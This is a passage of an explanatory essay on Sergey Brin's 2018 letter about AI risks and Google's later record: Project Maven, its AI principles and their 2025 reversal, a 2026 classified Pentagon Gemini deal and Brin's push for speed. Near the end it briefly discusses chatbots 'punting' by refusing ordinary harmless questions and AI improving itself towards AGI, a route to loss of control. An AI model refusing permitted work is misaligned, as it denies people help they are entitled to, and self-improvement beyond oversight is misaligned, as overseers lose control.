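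The letters others wrote in between were cheerful about AI. In the *2015 Founders' Letter*, Page and Pichai celebrated the victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Pichai wrote that "the ultimate winner is humanity" and hoped that AI would eventually help with climate change and cancer diagnosis. Page named no dangers from AI in his 2016 letter, the last before Brin's, or in Google's *2013 Founders' Letter*. In the 2013 letter, he seemed to worry that companies become irrelevant when they make only small improvements.

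Business Insider's broader claim, that Brin had changed his tone about technology in general, is weaker. In a note at the start of Google's *2012 Founders' Letter*, he had already asked whether technologies such as self-driving cars would "ultimately be good for the world" and said that nobody could be certain. He wrote that change is sometimes negative, giving distraction, stress and too much choice as examples. He was optimistic "on balance", but thought Google had to work hard to make sure its contributions were beneficial.

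This is much the same argument as in 2018, with an open question, an admission that technology has costs, and an optimistic ending. The harms Brin named in 2018 were more serious, though, because a government might want to regulate manipulation and unsafe machines, while stress and too much choice are only irritations. In 2018 he also acknowledged that people around the world were already raising such issues, whereas in 2012 he had offered the doubts as his own.

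The new tone did not last. In Alphabet's letter a year later, Pichai wrote of a "deep responsibility to get this right" and pointed to the company's new AI principles, but he listed no dangers from AI and, as in letters before Brin's, presented it mainly as a success. He was willing to discuss the company's problems with shareholders, and wrote frankly about misinformation and hate speech on YouTube.

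### An admission that mattered, or one that cost nothing

The letter arguably mattered even if it wasn't a warning. Brin was president of Alphabet, which owned two of the world's leading AI laboratories, and he and Page controlled the company. It was easier for Musk to criticise those laboratories because he didn't run Google. Brin raised the possibility of manipulation with the shareholders of an advertising business, in a yearly letter that the company usually uses to celebrate its products. Nobody could later say that Alphabet's leaders had been unaware of these questions in 2018. His moderate tone may also have helped, because a shareholder who would have dismissed talk of immortal dictators might have accepted that a self-driving car needs proper testing.

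One argument against reading the letter as a warning is that Brin immediately followed his questions with reassurances about research and Alphabet's lead in ethics, which makes the dangers a reason to trust Alphabet. Candour also carried little risk at the time, because after the Facebook scandal and the death in Tempe, a letter that ignored the public mood might have harmed the company more than one that acknowledged it.

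Some Slashdot readers immediately doubted that the letter was a warning. One called it "less of a warning" and more "like a virtue signal", arguing that a real warning would say what to look out for and what had to change inside Brin's own company. Another thought it was a disclaimer, so that the company could later say it had told everyone so. A third said that people who work with AI have "some concerns", and complained that the media trivialise these concerns by inflating them into an apocalypse.

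The sceptics are right that the letter committed Alphabet to nothing anyone could check. An admission usually earns trust because the speaker gives something up by making it, and Brin gave up nothing. The letter still had some value, because Brin had signed a statement that a company like his must act with "deep responsibility, care, and humility", and employees, reporters and shareholders could quote that back to him.

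## Did Google and Brin act as the letter said they should?

Google was already facing a test of the "responsibility, care, and humility" that Brin called for when he published the letter. Its staff had spent much of March and April 2018 arguing over Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme. Google wrote rules for its AI that June and kept the strictest of them for more than six years before deleting them. Brin defended the Pentagon contract. Since he returned to working on AI, he has spoken far more about speed than about danger.

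### Project Maven

Google won its part of Maven in September 2017. It worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, which kept its involvement hidden until Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the deal in March 2018. The military's 1,100 drones recorded more video than people could easily process, and the Pentagon wanted software to help analysts interpret it. The Intercept said the purpose was to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State.

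Google described the work more mildly. According to 9to5Google's *Googler petition asks Sundar Pichai to end AI project involving military drones*, the company said it was supplying open-source software that its cloud customers could already get, and that the software would only flag images for people to review. Google called the project "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes". Both descriptions could be true. The software might only label a truck in a video, but the staff worried that someone else could use the label to decide where to fire.

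Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a petition to Pichai by 4 April. They wanted Google to leave Maven and promise never to "build warfare technology". They argued that similar work by Microsoft and Amazon was no excuse. The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

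On 11 April Google held debates for its staff about the contract. Sixteen days later Brin published his letter without mentioning the subject. The Intercept later reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, though executives had played the contract down as worth $9 million, an amount that a letter to shareholders could reasonably leave out. Thousands of Google employees had also just asked whether the company should build AI for war, a more pointed question than any of the five in Brin's letter.

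In late May, Brin argued to staff that it was better for peace if the world's militaries worked with international companies like Google, and not only with traditional defence contractors. We have only a paraphrase of his remarks, because the New York Times learned of them from two employees. Pressman (2018), in *As AI Goes to War, Debate Over Regulation Must Heat Up*, called this argument "a rationalization that could justify almost any unethical or risky decision" and concluded that the public probably couldn't rely on technology companies to police themselves.

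Pressman's objection is fair, since any company can say that a worse one would otherwise get the contract. But Brin's argument has some merit. A company with staff and customers in many countries has more to lose from a scandal than a contractor that sells mainly to one government, so it might refuse more requests. This only helps if the company can see what the military does with its software and is willing to say no.

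Others defended the contract more directly. In April Google said it was "intended to save lives and save people from having to do highly tedious work". In *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn't Here Yet*, Harshaw (2018) quoted this and mocked the company for abandoning the project within two months. He also interviewed Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had written a book on autonomous weapons. Scharre told him that drones spend most of their time watching and following people, and that Maven was essentially a way to handle the many images this produces.

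The opponents won, but did not get everything they had asked for. Nearly a dozen employees had resigned, and more than 700 academics had signed a letter of their own. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google kept working on the contract until March 2019 and did not rule out other military AI contracts. Palantir, a data company that works closely with the US military, then took over Maven, according to The Next Web. Brin had a point to that extent, because the work continued after Google left.

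### The AI Principles and the five questions

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June, six days after Greene's announcement and six weeks after Brin's letter. He wrote in the introduction that "such powerful technology raises equally powerful questions about its use", which sounds rather like Brin's letter. But the letter probably didn't prompt the principles. Google had already said in March, in response to complaints about Maven, that it was working to "develop policies and safeguards" for machine learning.

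Google listed seven aims. Its AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available for uses that fit these principles.

Google's AI principles address three of Brin's five questions. On safety, Google promised to follow the best practices of AI safety research, test some systems in constrained environments and monitor them after release. It was more definite than Brin about fairness, which had been his vaguest question. It named the characteristics that matter most, such as race, gender, income and political belief, and acknowledged that it isn't always simple to tell fair bias from unfair bias. On his question about what happens "under the hood", Google promised only "relevant explanations" and a chance to appeal. These might help someone whom a system has turned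 down for a loan, but they don't commit Google to finding out how its neural networks work.

Google's AI principles don't mention two of the letter's concerns, jobs and manipulation. Google promised to weigh "social and economic factors", which could include employment. The closest the principles come to addressing manipulation is a promise to limit "potentially harmful or abusive applications", which concerns what other people might do with Google's tools.

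Privacy and scientific standards were new, but the most important addition was a list of four things Google would not build:

- technologies that would probably do harm on the whole
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose" or use is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury
- surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

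This went well beyond the letter. Outsiders have some chance of finding out whether a company has built a weapon, which is easier to check than whether it has been humble.

The wording left much open to interpretation, however. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose", or which international norms Google meant. The ban on harmful technologies also had an exception for cases where Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and Harshaw sarcastically criticized the idea that military training is unrelated to injuring people.

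It isn't even clear that the principles would have ruled out Maven. If the project was as "non-offensive" as Google said, its principal purpose was to sort video. The answer depends on whether helping an analyst find a target counts as "directly" facilitating injury, which the principles don't specify. The principles also didn't stop Google from working with the Pentagon. In December 2022, while the pledge was still in force, the company won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract.

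### How Google dropped the pledge

Google removed all four exclusions on 4 February 2025. It had already allowed for changes, since by April 2024 its page of principles included the words "this list may evolve".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They thought that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to build AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention the deleted promises. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that when the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred the agency to the same post.

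Their reasoning could justify some work on weapons, if one accepts that democracies need them and that rivals will build them anyway, but it hardly explains the change on surveillance. Google had ruled out only surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and a company that wants democracies to lead because they respect human rights should find that promise easy to keep.

Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, objected two weeks later. In a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2025), they complained that the "vague language" of Google's post left unclear what the company would refuse to build, and they asked whether it was already developing a weapon. They also quoted the new principles, which promise "appropriate human oversight" in line with international law and human rights, as well as testing, safeguards and the avoidance of unfair bias. The revision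 therefore kept safety and fairness, two of the subjects Brin had raised in 2018, but reduced the fourth exclusion to a standard for oversight.

### The Pentagon deal of 2026

Google's military work then grew quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service for its staff that runs on Google's Gemini models. In March 2026 Google offered Gemini agents to the department's three million personnel on unclassified systems, and classified work was the next step.

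On 27 April 2026, eight years to the day after Brin's letter, about 600 employees urged Pichai to refuse the Pentagon deal. They wrote that harmful uses on classified systems "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Google confirmed the deal the next day. It allows the Pentagon to use Gemini on its classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web, the contract states that Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control.

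Critics think those words have little force. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that Google lacked the kind of contractual guarantee against mass surveillance that OpenAI seemed to have obtained. On his reading, Google must remove any safeguard in the model that stops the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and called the outcome "shameful".

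Google also had arguments in its favour. A spokesperson repeated the company's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products, so refusing was much riskier than it had been in 2018. One DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal conceded that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run inside a drone, but he was more worried about the precedent for later systems.

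Google did withdraw from one project in February 2026, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after advancing in it. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. If so, Google still draws a line between selling a general-purpose model and building a particular weapon. The 2018 principles had already listed that distinction as a factor in judging projects.

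The 2026 protest was also smaller, with about 1,000 signatures on the open letter by early May, a quarter of the Maven total. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

The classified deal is close to what Brin recommended in May 2018, when he wanted militaries to work with companies like Google. But his argument that Google's involvement would be good for peace depends on the company being a restraining influence. Google is poorly placed to be one because it can't see what anyone asks Gemini on a network cut off from the internet.

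### Brin's return to AI

Pichai did not take up Brin's five questions in the next Founders' Letter, and Brin gave up his day-to-day role in late 2019. By 2023 he was back in the office three or four days a week, working on Gemini. In March 2024 he said he had more or less ended his retirement because the "trajectory of AI is so exciting", as Fortune (2024) reported. His 2018 letter had asked how people could understand AI systems, but he said on the same occasion that Google was still not sure why its own model "leans left in many cases".

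Brin's most revealing text since the letter is a memo he sent to Google's Gemini researchers in February 2025, three weeks after the company dropped its weapons pledge. The Verge printed it in full in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*. Brin wrote that "the final race to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, was "afoot" and that Google had to "turbocharge" its efforts. He recommended working 60 hours a week and being in the office at least every weekday.

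He also wrote that "AGI will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself", the prospect that worries people who fear losing control of AI. In 2018 Brin had listed AutoML, an early step in that direction, among eleven uses of the technology. In the memo, he treated self-improvement as the way to reach AGI and concluded that Google's AI must get better at writing code, but none of his nine points concerns safety.

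Brin wrote to a few hundred colleagues that "We can't keep building nanny products", because Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds". The Verge took this as an apparent push to remove Gemini's guardrails. On a milder reading, a "punt" is a chatbot's refusal to answer an ordinary question, which annoys people without protecting anyone. Brin did not distinguish filters that block harmless requests from those that block dangerous ones, though a reader who remembered the letter might have expected him to. But he was writing about how to work, not setting company policy, and he held no executive post, only a seat on Alphabet's board.

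In a December 2025 conversation at Stanford, which appears in full in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Brin counted caution among Google's mistakes. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, but he said the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He described a fear of embarrassment more than of harm. Even so, in 2018 he might have counted such a delay as "care".

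Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, then asked him whether people were ready for the speed at which AI was advancing. Brin replied that "even though there are doom and gloom forecasts here and there", everybody was "pretty well empowered". He added that the systems were "periodically dumb enough that you're always like supervising them anyway". He didn't say which forecasts he meant or why he doubted them. His reassurance also won't hold for long, because it depends on obvious mistakes by systems he was working to improve.

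Brin was still modest about prediction. He said it is "just not known" whether intelligence has a ceiling, and that AI's effect on careers is "super hard to predict", though he was certain it would have one. Half-jokingly, he advised students not to abandon computer science for comparative literature just because AI could write code, since it was probably even better at comparative literature. But he still had no answer to the question about employment he had asked seven years earlier.

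Brin took questions again in June 2026 at AGI House, a meeting place for AI entrepreneurs near San Francisco. Yara (2026) published a long account in Chinese, *谢尔盖·布林现身"开放麦*. Brin said the Gemini team was putting most of its effort into using its tools to build better tools, such as having AI monitor training runs or produce training data. He was inclined to define AGI as AI that can improve itself, but said "able to do anything a person can" might be the better definition. He also said that even Gemini's makers don't fully know the limits of what it can do. Someone worried about safety would count that as a problem, but Brin mentioned it to explain why it is hard to keep up with the models. He then described how adding "let's think step by step" to a request improved their answers.

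When someone asked what people would still do after superintelligence, Brin pointed to chess and Go, where people kept playing after computers beat the best human players, and Go players became stronger. Spectators watch chess because people are playing it, but most employers only want the work done, so the comparison doesn't help much with jobs. Brin had no idea what comes after AGI, according to Montti (2026) in *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*.

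In December 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*, repeated remarks Brin had made at Stanford a year earlier, mostly about how unhappy he had been in retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez also noted that Business Insider had reported that September that Brin's influence over Gemini was growing, partly because he can get past the company's bureaucracy and secure resources for the project. He could presumably do the same for work on the questions he asked in 2018.
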